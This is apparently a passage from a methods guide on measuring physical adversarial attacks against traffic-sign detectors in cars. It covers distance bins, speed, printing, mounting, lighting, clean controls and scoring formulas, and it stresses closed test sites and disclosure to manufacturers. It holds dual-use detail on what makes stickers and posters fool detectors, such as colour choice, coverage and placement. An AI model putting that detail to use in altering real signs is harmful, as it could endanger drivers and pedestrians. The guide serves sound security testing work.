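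If the car changes speed, it collects more frames per metre where it is slower. Suppose an attack succeeds in 90% of frames between 30 and 15 m and in 30% of frames between 15 m and the sign. At a constant speed, the rate for the whole approach is 60%. If the driver halves the speed at 15 m, the second half of the road supplies two-thirds of the frames and the rate falls to 50%, although neither the sign nor the detector has changed. Eykholt and colleagues drove at speeds from 0 to 20 mph in their 2017 road test and gave one rate for each drive-by test, so a reader cannot tell how speed affected it. Reporting a separate rate for each distance bin largely removes the problem.

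Even at a steady speed, more frames show the sign at small sizes than at large ones. Wang and colleagues derived in 2023 that the number of frames showing a sign at a given pixel width is inversely proportional to the square of that width. Half the frames from a 30 m approach come from beyond 15 m, where the sign in the 60° example is 42 to 84 pixels wide. A single rate for the whole approach therefore mostly reflects frames in which the sign appears small.

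Speed also matters because some software combines frames. A tracker, the component that follows an object from one frame to the next, usually drops the object after a fixed number of misses. Wang's group took one setting, six frames, from Baidu Apollo. At 20 frames per second, a car travels 0.7 m in six frames at 5 mph and 4.7 m at 35 mph. A pattern that works over only 2 m of road could therefore make the tracker drop the sign in a slow test but not at normal speed.

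More frames per metre can also work against the attacker. Wang and colleagues tested production cars at 5 mph, the speed limit of their rooftop car park. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after it had been visible for one second, the shortest time the researchers tried. For those cars to store the sign, the attack has to fail over only 2.2 m of road at 5 mph, compared with 11 m at 25 mph. A hiding attack that fails at 5 mph might therefore do better at road speed.

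Slow tests understate motion blur, but in daylight the blur should be small. A roadside sign moves across the image at a speed of focal length × sideways distance × car speed ÷ distance². For the 60° camera at 25 mph and a sign 3 m to the side, this gives 62 pixels per second at 30 m and about 560 at 10 m. With an exposure of 1/500 of a second, plausible in daylight, the sign smears by a tenth of a pixel at 30 m and about one pixel at 10 m. At dusk, with an exposure of 1/60, the smear at 10 m grows to 9 pixels and could erase fine detail. Vibration adds more blur, which is harder to calculate.

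A sensible plan is to make most passes slowly and steadily, to get enough frames at each distance, and to repeat some at the speed of the road the test represents. The tester can run the detector on every frame of the slow footage, but should not use a subset of those frames to stand in for a fast drive without comparing the two. Eykholt and colleagues scored every tenth frame of their drive-by videos and saw no significant change when they tried every fifteenth. This suggests that skipping more frames makes little difference, but it does not test the effect of speed.

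### Choosing the bins and the starting point

Most researchers who report rates by distance use 5 m bins. They need bins because a pattern can work at one distance and fail at another. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), by Lu's group, relied on the idea that patterns weaken with distance, so a car would first recognise the sign correctly from far away, and a majority vote over recent frames would protect it later.

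Later results do not support this as a general rule. Zhao's hiding attack and most of those that Wang's group filmed worked better far away, while Wu and colleagues, who added three patterns to video digitally, found that the detector followed the sign at a distance and lost it closer in. The sign sizes for which the attacker computed the pattern partly explain the difference. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, a pattern computed for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 81% of cases between 15 and 20 m and in 7% between 4 and 5 m. A pattern computed for 30 to 416 pixels hid it in 1% and 99% of cases, respectively. Averaging over the approach would obscure this reversal, and testing at only one of these distances would give very misleading results.

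Distance bins of equal length cover unequal ranges of sign width in pixels. With the 60° camera, the sign grows from 42 to 51 pixels wide between 30 and 25 m, but from 126 to 253 between 10 and 5 m. The nearest bins are worth splitting in two if there are enough frames. Reporting the sign's pixel width at every bin edge would also let people with other cameras use the results. The bin edges should fall near the stopping distances for the speeds of interest. With hard automated braking, edges at 15, 20 and 25 m suit speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

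The tester has to know the distance at which each frame was taken to put it in the right bin. At 25 mph, a timing error of half a second shifts a frame by 5.6 m, which is more than one bin. Marks on the road help, and the tester can check the distance by applying the pixel formula to the sign's width in the frame. At 30 m, an error of one pixel in that width changes the calculated distance by about 0.7 m.

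Testers should set the maximum distance by driving towards a clean sign before they put up any adversarial sign. Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 with four detectors and a phone camera. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector found the clean stop sign.

| Distance | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
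| 15–20 m | 31% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 12% | 89% | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 7% | 52% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 1% | 25% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No single range suits all four detectors. YOLOv2 does not detect even an unaltered sign in the farthest 10 m of a 30 m test, so an attack cannot have any effect there. A 30 m limit leaves out distances at which YOLOv5 still detects the sign up to half the time, and even 45 m is too short to show where Faster R-CNN begins to detect it.

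Counting frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign anyway can double an attack's success rate. Wang and colleagues reported an overall success rate of 71.2% for the RP2 pattern against YOLOv2, the unweighted average of nine distance bins from 4 to 45 m. In five of those bins the detector never found the clean sign, and the pattern scored 100% or just under. The other four bins average 35%. The tester should film at distances where the detector misses the clean sign, to show where detection starts, but leave those distances out of the average.

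For an appearing attack, which has no clean sign to hide, testers can set the range in the same way by using a real sign of the type it imitates. Ma and colleagues stopped at 30 m, where Faster R-CNN still detected their false stop sign in every frame of the last distance bin. The attack therefore works to at least 30 m, but its maximum range is unknown.

Finding the starting point is harder on a production car, which does not show when it first detects a speed-limit sign. A tester could estimate it by adapting Wang and colleagues' memory experiment, in which they parked the car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, and drove past the spot to see whether the car displayed it. The tester could repeat this from increasing distances until the display stays blank, then start the adversarial runs beyond that distance. Starting at 30 m when a car can recognise the clean sign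 from 50 m would leave out 1.8 seconds of driving at 25 mph, long enough for three of the four cars to store the sign.

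## Printing, mounting and filming the signs

Printing, mounting and filming can each make a sign harder to detect even if it has no adversarial pattern. Testers therefore have to prepare clean signs along with the adversarial ones and film them all the same way.

### Size and material

A poster should be as large as the sign it replaces. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) printed the posters for *DARTS* 30 inches (76 cm) square, the width of an ordinary US stop sign. Stickers need much less paper. Zhao and colleagues bought a real stop sign and covered 20% to 25% of its face with stickers made on a desktop laser printer. On a 76 cm octagon, that is 960 to 1,200 cm², or less than two sheets of A4.

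They chose this coverage after a digital test in which the attack succeeded about 90% of the time with a fifth of the sign covered and about 97% with a quarter covered. A test report should therefore state how much of the sign was covered. The paper strips in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* covered about 19% of a speed-limit sign.

Unlike paper, most US road signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends light from a car's headlamps back towards the car. FHWA's *Sign Retroreflectivity* gives the official rule, from section 2A.21 of the MUTCD, that a sign must be retroreflective or illuminated so that it shows the same shape and a similar colour by day and by night. TxDOT also includes retroreflectivity or illumination in a sign's uniform design, along with its shape, colours and dimensions.

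Headlamps add little light in daylight, so a paper print is a reasonable substitute for a real sign if the tester also films a clean paper print. At night, a paper poster will look much darker than the sign it covers, and paper stickers on a real sign will look like dark patches whatever their colours. A night test therefore needs a pattern printed on retroreflective sheeting. Testers can order it using two industry specifications, ASTM D4956, which lists nine types of sheeting, and AASHTO M268, which lists four and applies to finished signs, including digitally printed ones. The surface also has to be dry. FHWA warns that dew and frost scatter the light, so much less of it returns to the driver.

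### Colour and gloss

Zhao and colleagues kept the saturation of their patterns low because they had noticed that pale, greyish colours printed more accurately than vivid ones. Eykholt and colleagues penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

A tester who receives a finished pattern can only check how it prints. One cheap check is to print a strip of the pattern's main colours, photograph it outdoors with the test camera and compare the photo with the original file before ordering a full-size print. If the colours are badly wrong, the attack may fail because of the printing rather than because the recognition system resisted it.

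How much colour error matters depends on the pattern. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes printed posters that are laid on the road and make a detector report objects that are not there. Lighting, colour error and reflectivity largely determined whether posters that imitated the road surface worked, but affected vivid posters less. Wrinkles and partial covering usually only shifted the false object's position. The tests used road posters and a different kind of detector, so the result may not carry over to signs, but it suggests that testers should worry more about colour than about small creases.

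Strong contrast may help on signs too. Zhao and colleagues made one set of stickers mainly red to blend in with the stop sign. Outdoors, these stickers hid the sign from YOLOv3 in about 30% of frames, compared with more than 50% for their other styles. They suspected that the red was too similar to the sign's background colour.

Matt paper is a safer choice than glossy paper, which adds glare. In road tests, Zhao's group got the best results in bright light that did not fall directly on the print, because direct sun caused heavy reflections. If the adversarial print needs a protective film, the clean print needs the same film, because film changes both colour and gloss.

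### Placing the stickers

A sticker attack is designed for stickers placed exactly where the attacker's software put them. Eykholt and colleagues printed their patterns on paper, cut them out and stuck them to a real stop sign by hand. Stickers resembling abstract art caused their classifier to label the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 test photographs, but stickers imitating graffiti did so in only 10. The researchers suggested that the graffiti stickers might not have matched the intended regions of the sign.

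Poor placement is unlikely to fully explain the five failures. All of them were in photographs taken from 10 feet (3 m) or closer, but a sticker that is 2 cm out of place is off by the same fraction of the sign's width at every distance.

A paper stencil makes sticker placement more accurate. The tester prints the outline of the sign at full size, cuts openings for the stickers, lines the stencil up with the sign's edges and lettering, and applies the stickers through the openings. When software shrinks a 76 cm sign to 32 pixels for a classifier, each pixel covers 2.4 cm, so an error of a few millimetres hardly matters. A detector can be more sensitive to placement errors. With the 60° camera described earlier, an error of 1 cm is about three pixels in an image taken from 5 m, but only half a pixel from 30 m.

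A straight-on photograph taken after the stickers are in place records any remaining error. Using a separate sign for each pattern also helps, because a tester who removes and reapplies stickers between runs will not put them back in exactly the same place.

### The clean control

The experiment in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* shows why a clean print is necessary. In 2017, Lu's group printed ordinary stop signs and adversarial versions on large posters, cut them out and fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign. They drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO running in the car at two frames per second.

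YOLO first detected both the clean and the adversarial printed signs from closer than it did a real sign. Lu and colleagues explained that the prints were smaller and blurrier than a real sign and reflected less light. If they had compared the adversarial prints only with the real sign, they would have wrongly attributed the later detection to the adversarial patterns.

The signs' small size could by itself account for much of the delay in detecting them. The researchers fitted most of the signs four to a poster measuring 34 by 44 inches. In two rows of two, each sign could be at most 17 inches (43 cm) wide. If a detector first detects a 30-inch sign at 30 m, it will first detect a 17-inch copy at about 17 m, with or without a pattern.

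The group also printed 100 cropped images of stop signs on A4 paper, along with adversarial versions, and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. From 1.5 m, YOLO missed 73% of the prints made with one method of attack, but it also missed 72% of the clean prints. From 0.5 m, it missed 71% of the adversarial prints and 35% of the clean ones, so the pattern raised the miss rate by about 36 percentage points at that distance.

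The right control depends on the kind of attack.

| Sign to film | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean printed sign | Real sign | The effect of printing |
| Adversarial poster | Clean printed sign | The effect of the pattern |
| Real sign with plain stickers | Real sign | The effect of covering part of the sign |
| Real sign with adversarial stickers | Real sign with plain stickers | The effect of the pattern |
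| Poster for an appearing attack | Ordinary poster of the same size | The effect of the pattern |

The test should include plain stickers with the same size, position and paper as the adversarial ones. Without them, a tester can show that the stickers hid the sign but not that the computed pattern was needed, because blank paper might have worked as well.

Matching the material also matters when comparing attacks. In their 2017 tests, Eykholt and colleagues used a printed stop sign for the poster attack and a real one for the sticker attack, so any difference between the two results could come partly from the sign material.

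Detectors also make occasional mistakes on clean signs. In one of Lu's drives, YOLO labelled an adversarial print a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in the rest. The researchers attributed this to low resolution and ordinary error. They recommended taking several images in the same conditions, because ordinary errors tend to be scattered while adversarial effects tend to be consistent.

### Height, pole and background

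Sitawarin and colleagues used a mounting that other testers could copy, sticking each poster to a pole at the side of the road, 2 m above the ground. They filmed with an action camera behind the windscreen as the car approached from about 25 m at 16 km/h. Their software detected circles in the image and passed each one to a classifier of German signs, so nobody had to crop the sign by hand. It processed every fifth frame of the 30 frames-per-second video, which gives about 34 frames per approach, or one every 0.7 m.

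The researchers tested two signs of each of three kinds, with three runs per result. The classifier reported the attacker's chosen sign in 93% of frames for altered traffic signs, 53% for altered company logos and 97% for coloured designs on blank discs. The researchers had picked patterns that did well in a simulation, so these figures describe good prints rather than typical ones. The percentages also exclude frames in which the software found no circle, so they don't measure how often it missed the sign.

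Mounting the signs at a height of 2 m is realistic. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), which describes an attack that shines infrared light on signs, gives 2 m as the typical height in Europe and 5 to 7 feet (1.5 to 2.1 m) in the United States. The attack also allows for signs mounted up to 6° out of level. A tester can easily stay within that limit with a spirit level, and should mount every sign the same way.

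An attack looks stronger when the sign is filmed without a pole. Zhao and colleagues filmed the same kind of hiding attack outdoors with and without a pole under the sign, at distances from 25 m to 1 m, with the camera pointing at the sign throughout. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Detector | With a pole | Without a pole |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 76.6% |
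| Faster R-CNN | 67% | 81% |

The likely reason is that the detectors learned from photographs in which stop signs usually stand on poles, so a sign held by hand or leaning against a wall is harder for them to recognise. The comparison did not include clean signs, which the detectors may also have missed more often without a pole. Either way, a test without a pole would overstate the danger on a real road, and Zhao's group used a pole in all their other experiments.

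Background has a similar effect, since the group's hiding attacks also worked better indoors than outdoors. The sign should stand beside a road, in front of scenery a driver would normally see. No other traffic signs should be in view, because the software could count a detection of one as a detection of the test sign. Filming one approach to the bare pole will reveal false detections caused by the background.

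### Fixed positions, then a drive

In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues proposed a two-stage test. The tester first photographs the sign from set distances and angles, then films it from a moving car as both change continuously.

The first stage used the 15 positions described earlier, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) from the sign, with the camera at about the same height throughout. The classifier named the clean sign correctly from every position, so the requirement that it do so excluded nothing.

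For the second stage, they fixed a phone to a car and drove along a straight track at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), filming clean and adversarial signs from about 250 feet (76 m) away until the car had passed them. They took every tenth frame and cropped it to the sign. The classifier again named the clean sign correctly in every frame.

The table gives the share of photographs or frames in which the classifier classified the sign as the type the attacker had chosen. LISA-CNN classifies American signs. GTSRB-CNN classifies German signs, and the researchers retrained it to recognise American stop signs.

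| Altered sign and target | Classifier | Fixed positions | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign poster, as 45 mph limit | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Right-turn poster, as stop sign | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 (73%) | – |
| Graffiti stickers, as 45 mph limit | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (67%) | – |
| Abstract stickers, as 45 mph limit | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers, as 80 km/h limit | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |

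The abstract stickers show why both stages are useful. On LISA-CNN, they worked from every fixed position but failed in about 15% of the frames from the drive. In some of the photographs, they had fooled the classifier only narrowly. From 5 feet away and 15° to the side, for example, the classifier gave the speed limit a score of 0.39 and the stop sign 0.30, and a little blur or a different crop could have reversed the order.

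Twelve of the protocol's 15 fixed positions were within 20 feet (6 m) of the sign, and none was farther than 12 m. For a test out to 30 m, a tester should add positions at 15, 20, 25 and 30 m, with the camera placed where the car's lane would be.

The drives have the opposite problem, because their overall rate depends mostly on frames from more than 30 m away. At a steady 20 mph and 30 frames per second, a 76 m approach produces about 256 frames. Taking every tenth frame leaves 26, one for every 3 m, and only 10 of them come from the last 30 m. Now that processing takes little time, there is little reason not to run the system on every frame and work out afterwards how a slower system would have performed.

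Eykholt's group did not control the light, which ranged from indoor lighting to daylight. The comparison with clean signs accounts for some of this variation, but it can't show whether the attack worked better in one kind of light than another.

### A grid of distances, angles and weather

Zhao and colleagues controlled more of the conditions. They divided the distance from 5 to 25 m into four 5 m bins and used two ordinary phones to film a separate clip in each bin while moving towards the sign. They did this at angles of 0°, 30°, 45° and 60°, on a sunny day and a cloudy day, always between 1 and 3 pm. This gave 32 combinations of distance, angle and weather for each attack.

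With separate clips, the tester knows which bin each frame belongs to without working out the car's position. But the clips do not form a continuous approach, so they cannot show how a tracker or a vehicle's memory would respond to a mixture of hits and misses.

Hiding attacks worked better far away, and appearing attacks worked better close up. Zhao's group attributed both results to the detector getting more detail from nearby objects. At short range, it gets enough detail from a real stop sign to recognise it despite the stickers. An appearing attack needs the detector to pick up false features from the poster, and these fade with distance and at wide angles. On the cloudy day, the false sign appeared in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 m, at all four angles.

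Some of the hiding attack's success at long range could come from frames in which YOLOv3 would have missed any stop sign. By the researchers' figures, averaged over the four angles, YOLOv3 missed a clean sign in about 15% of frames between 20 and 25 m and in less than 1% between 10 and 15 m. The hiding attack's success rates at those distances were 89% and 70%. If YOLOv3 also missed the adversarial sign in every frame where it would have missed the clean one, the attack hid the sign in (89 − 15) ÷ 85, or about 87%, of the frames between 20 and 25 m in which a clean sign would have been detected. That is still well above the 70% rate between 10 and 15 m.

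The detector therefore missed the clean sign too rarely to explain much of the difference. It probably still found the clean sign at long range but gave it a lower score, so a smaller drop from the stickers was enough to push the score below the threshold. Testers could check this by saving the scores for clean signs as well as the detections.

How much the appearing attack weakens at long range also depends on the detector and the pattern. When Ma and colleagues filmed their false stop sign on a sunny day in 2025, YOLOv4 detected it in every frame within 10 m but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 m. Faster R-CNN detected the same poster in every frame at all distances.

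Zhao's group also drove past the signs on a sunny day, starting 25 m away. The sign stood either on the right of a straight road or on the corner of a crossroads where the car turned left. A passenger filmed the sign with a phone mounted above the glove compartment.

| Route and speed | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, 6 km/h | 75% | 63% |
| Straight road, 30 km/h | 72% | 76% |
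| Crossroads, 6 km/h | 64% | 81% |
| Crossroads, 30 km/h | 60% | 78% |

Both attacks still worked when filmed from a car instead of with a hand-held camera, and the hiding attack lost only a few points at the higher speed. The appearing attack gained 13 points on the straight road, but speed may not have been the cause. At 30 km/h the car covers 25 m in three seconds, which gives 90 frames at 30 frames per second. Thirteen per cent of those is about 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds of video, a difference that one brief reflection could have caused.

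The way the passenger filmed may also have affected the result. A phone turned towards the sign keeps it in view for longer than a car's own camera would. A camera fixed rigidly behind the windscreen and aimed along the road is closer to the car's own camera.

### Measuring the light

Words such as "sunny" are too vague to describe the light. A light meter measures the light falling on a surface, in lux. Wang and colleagues tested cars on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm and kept to a range of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Ma and colleagues reported about 18,000 lux for their sunny condition, 7,000 for cloudy and 80 for night. The brightest outdoor setting simulated for *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* was 5,000 lux, which is dimmer than Ma and colleagues' cloudy condition.

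The readings also depend on where the meter points. A meter held flat under the sky can give a very different figure from one held against the sign. The most important reading is at the face of the sign, with the meter pointing the same way as the sign, and the tester should take it before every run.

Light affected one of Ma's posters much more than another. The false stop sign succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while the false 5 km/h speed-limit sign succeeded in at least 96.6% of frames in all three conditions. A test on one sunny afternoon therefore doesn't show whether a poster will work in other light. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* predicts that its posters would do badly in rain and at night, but its experiments included neither.

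### Exposure and reflections

Cameras normally adjust exposure and colour balance to the whole scene, so a bright sky can make the sign too dark and a dark row of trees can make it too bright. If the white parts of a print reach the highest value the camera can record, any faint pattern in them disappears. The tester should check a few frames from every distance bin for this before filming the full set.

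Colour balance can shift even when brightness looks right, as with the red stop sign in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*. Filming a colour chart beside the sign at the start and end of a session lets the tester measure such shifts.

Locking the camera's settings makes clean and adversarial runs easier to compare, but automatic settings are more realistic because a car's camera also has to adjust to the light. On automatic, however, the camera may expose a pale poster differently from a red sign. With a phone or action camera, a reasonable compromise is to lock the settings for the main runs, reset them whenever the light changes noticeably, and repeat a few runs on automatic.

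The sun's position determines where glare appears. When the sun is behind the car, it fully lights the face of the sign but may reflect off it into the lens at some point on the approach. The face is in shade against a bright sky when the sun is behind the sign. The tester should note the direction of the road and the time of each run in order to check a sudden failure at one distance against the sun's position. A dark cloth on the dashboard reduces reflections in the windscreen.

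### The order of filming

Outdoor light changes during a session, and the sun's direction changes by roughly 15° every hour. If the tester films all the clean signs at 1 pm and all the adversarial ones at 3 pm, the difference between their results will include the effect of two hours' change in the light.

Outdoor tests are slow because the driver has to circle back to the start for every run and someone has to change the sign for every new pattern. Wang and colleagues made three runs past each of 14 signs, which took over two hours per car, or about three minutes per run. They estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, and that the light would have changed completely by then.

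Filming in short blocks solves most of this problem. Each block contains one run past every sign, clean and adversarial, in a random order. With four signs and three minutes per run, a block takes 12 minutes plus the time needed to change signs. If a cloud arrives halfway through the afternoon, it then affects all the signs about equally, and the tester can compare the signs within each block. Filming a few patterns this way is better than filming many patterns once each in steadily changing light.

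Before filming starts, the tester should write down the rule for discarding a run. A passing cloud or a bump in the road can justify repeating a run, but only if the tester would repeat a run with an unaltered sign for the same reason and decides without looking at the detector's output.

### Site safety and disclosure

An adversarial sign can affect any passing car with a camera, and a poster that hides a stop sign can also confuse people. Tests therefore need a site closed to other traffic. Wang and colleagues used the roof of a parking structure with no other vehicles or people present, and made sure that nobody could see the patterns from a public road.

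A privately owned site may still be unsuitable because, according to FHWA, the MUTCD's rules also apply to private roads open to public travel, such as those around a shopping centre. The tester should close the site, post someone at the entrance and bring a separate sign instead of altering one that drivers rely on.

Closing the gate is not enough to keep the signs out of public view. Ma's posters still worked at 30 m, so a poster facing a nearby street could cause a false reading in a stranger's car. The signs should face away from public roads and stay covered between runs, and someone should count the prints before leaving. During the runs, the driver should steer and brake without relying on the system under test.

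Testers who find a weakness in a real product should tell its maker before publishing. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars they tested, including those whose cars resisted the attacks, and agreed not to name the exact models. Zhao and colleagues contacted the developers of every detector they fooled and were still waiting for replies when they published. Hiding a product's name protects its users while the maker works on a fix, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the test on the same car. Testers can partly make up for this by publishing everything else: the size and material of the prints, the mounting, the camera settings, the light readings and the footage of the clean signs.

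## Scoring the frames by distance

After filming, the tester has frames of the clean sign and the adversarial sign, each with a distance and a detector output. Researchers use several formulas to turn these frames into a percentage, and different formulas can give 88% or 48% for the same footage. Averaging over a different stretch of road can also change which of two attacks looks stronger.

### Which frames count

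The simplest score is the plain share of frames described earlier, which ignores the clean sign. The stricter formula that Eykholt and colleagues wrote for RP2 in 2017 includes it:

RP2 rate = Σ 1{f(A(c)) = t and f(c) = y} ÷ Σ 1{f(c) = y}

Here c is a photograph of the clean sign, A(c) is a photograph of the altered sign from the same distance and angle, and f is the label the classifier gives. The correct label is y, and t is the label the attacker wants. 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts pairs of photographs. Both sums exclude pairs in which the classifier mislabels the clean sign. For a hiding attack, the condition on the altered sign becomes "the detector does not find it".

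*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* mixes the two approaches. It counts a hiding attack as successful in a frame only if the detector finds the clean sign and misses the adversarial one, but it divides the number of successes by the total number of frames. For misclassification attacks, it divides by the number of frames in which the detector classifies the clean sign correctly, as in the RP2 formula.

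Suppose a tester has 100 matched pairs of frames taken at 25 to 30 m. The detector finds the clean sign in 60 pairs. It finds the adversarial sign in 12 of those 60 and in none of the other 40.

| Formula | Calculation | Hiding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 88 ÷ 100 | 88% |
| RP2 | 48 ÷ 60 | 80% |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | 48 ÷ 100 | 48% |

All three formulas give the same score at close range, where the detector always finds the clean sign, but they diverge as the clean sign gets harder to detect. The plain share counts the detector's own misses as successes for the attack. The mixed formula understates the attack's success, because its score can never exceed the clean detection rate, which is 60% here.

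That limit may have affected the published results. Jia's group found that their detector did much worse on the clean speed-limit sign from about 25 m, and blamed the camera's resolution. On a cloudy day, their hiding attack scored 50% at distances of 25 to 30 m, with the camera roughly straight ahead of the sign. A perfect attack would also score 50% if the detector found the clean sign in half the frames.

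### Correcting for the clean sign

Matched pairs are easy to get from fixed positions but not from a moving car, because no two drives put the frames at exactly the same distances. The tester can instead compare the clean and adversarial detection rates within each distance bin:

loss due to the attack = 1 − (adversarial detection rate ÷ clean detection rate)

With detection rates of 60% and 12%, the loss is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. This matches the RP2 result because, in this example, the detector finds the adversarial sign only in pairs where it also finds the clean one. If some of the 12 detections came from pairs where it missed the clean sign, the RP2 formula would give a higher figure, up to 100%, so the loss is a cautious estimate of the RP2 result.

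Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, used a score of this kind because the plate reader they attacked often failed on an unaltered car. They photographed a licence plate from up to 50 feet (15 m) away with a printed border mounted behind it, then again without the border. One border, meant to disrupt reading, reduced correct reads by 49.2% across all photographs and by 60.0% in full sun.

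At night with a camera flash, the same border increased correct reads by 35%. The researchers think the border helped the detector locate the plate, which the flash then made easy to read. A plain failure rate can't fall below zero, so it would not have shown that the border was helping.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy also classed every photograph as a correct read, a misread, a read of the attacker's chosen number, or no plate found. A second border, designed to produce a chosen number, did so in 13.8% of photographs and reduced correct reads by 39.8%. Sign testers should record the same four outcomes so that readers can calculate either a targeted success rate or one that counts any error.

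The correction is unreliable when the clean detection rate is very low. If the detector finds the clean sign in 2 of 100 frames and the adversarial sign in 1, the loss is 50%, but it depends on a single frame. A sensible rule is to set a minimum clean detection rate, such as 50%, before filming and exclude any distance bin below it from the average.

Zhao's group faced this problem with SSD, one of the detectors in their transfer tests. SSD couldn't detect even a clean stop sign beyond 15 m, so they cut its clips to start at about 12.5 m. If they had scored the full 25 m, every frame beyond 15 m would have counted as a success for the attack. With the car moving at a steady speed, an attack that hid the sign in half the frames up to 15 m would then have scored 70%. The cut avoided this, but SSD's results cover only half the distance covered by the other detectors' results in the same table.

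The infrared attack in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* used a rotating display in front of the sign. With the display turning but its lights off, both classifiers identified the speed-limit sign correctly in every image from 5 to 20 m. Any errors with the lights on were therefore due to the lights, so the results need no correction.

An appearing attack needs a different correction, because its control is an ordinary poster. Suppose the detector reports a sign in 5% of frames with the ordinary poster and 62% with the adversarial one. The attack could have made a difference only in the 95% of frames where the ordinary poster produced no detection, so its corrected success rate is (62 − 5) ÷ 95, or 60%.

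### The best 100 frames in a row

Zhao and colleagues also reported the best result from any 100 consecutive frames filmed more than 10 m from the sign:

best-100 rate = largest number of successful frames in any 100 consecutive frames

At 30 frames per second, 100 frames last 3.3 seconds. The researchers wanted to know whether the attack succeeded in enough of those frames to cause the system to make a wrong decision.

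The best-100 rate can be much higher than the plain share. Outdoors, the red stickers hid the stop sign from Faster R-CNN in 31.2% of 715 frames, but their best-100 rate was 70%. Nearly a third of the 223 successful frames therefore fell within a single 3.3-second stretch.

The length of road covered in 100 frames depends on the camera's speed. Filming 24 m took 715 frames, or about 24 seconds, so the camera moved at roughly walking pace and covered a little over 3 m in 100 frames. A car at 25 mph travels 37 m in 100 frames, which is longer than a 30 m test. A high best-100 rate from slow filming therefore shows that the attack worked over a few metres, which a car at 25 mph would cover in about 0.3 seconds.

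Longer videos also contain more runs of 100 consecutive frames, so the attack has more chances to score high. The best-100 rate is therefore useful only alongside the plain share, the length of the video and the distance at which the best run occurred.

### Three attacks in six distance bins

Wang and colleagues tested rebuilt attacks outdoors and published hiding rates by distance for three of them. They ran white-box tests of RP2 on YOLOv2, SIB (from *Seeing isn't Believing*) on YOLOv3 and FTE (from *Fooling the Eyes*) on YOLOv5.

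| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

The average gives each bin equal weight. FTE's average of 47.5% does not show that the attack almost completely failed between 15 and 20 m.

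These hiding rates have no clean rates beside them. The next table compares the clean rates given earlier, from the group's 2023 study, with the share of frames in which each detector found the adversarial sign (100% minus the hiding rate).

| Distance | YOLOv2: clean / RP2 | YOLOv3: clean / SIB | YOLOv5: clean / FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% / 90.0% | 100% / 43.4% | 100% / 42.9% |
| 10–15 m | 71% / 76.2% | 100% / 18.0% | 100% / 86.4% |
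| 15–20 m | 31% / 34.6% | 100% / 0.8% | 100% / 96.9% |
| 20–25 m | 0% / 0.1% | 80% / 0% | 99% / 52.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% / 0% | 12% / 0% | 89% / 25.5% |

Beyond 10 m, YOLOv2 found the RP2 sign about as often as the clean one, so the pattern may have had no effect at those distances, even though its hiding rate reached 100%. SIB clearly worked between 15 and 20 m, where YOLOv3 found the clean sign in every frame and the SIB sign in fewer than 1%. Its 100% hiding rate between 25 and 30 m is weaker evidence, because YOLOv3 found the clean sign in only 12% of frames there.

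The clean and adversarial rates may come from different filming sessions, so small differences between them mean little. The RP2 footage is probably the same footage used for the group's 2023 figure of 71.2%, because extending the RP2 results to 45 m with three more bins at 100% would give exactly that average.

### How the range changes the ranking

The 30 m average ranks the attacks SIB, RP2, FTE. Averaging the same published rates over shorter ranges gives different rankings.

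| Range | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 25.9% | 70.6% | 73.0% |
| 0–15 m | 25.2% | 74.4% | 53.2% |
| 5–25 m | 49.8% | 84.5% | 30.4% |
| 15–30 m | 88.4% | 99.7% | 41.8% |
| 0–30 m | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

FTE scores more than twice as high as RP2 over the nearest 15 m, but less than half as high over the farthest 15 m. If the test had stopped at 10 m, FTE would even have scored slightly higher than SIB.

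Each attack faced a different version of YOLO, so these comparisons are between pairs of attacks and detectors. Wang and colleagues also ran transfer tests of both attacks on the same six detectors. Averaged over those detectors, RP2's hiding rate was 33% up to 15 m and 52% beyond, while FTE's was 32% and 40%. The range made less difference in these tests, though the averages could conceal larger swings in individual detectors.

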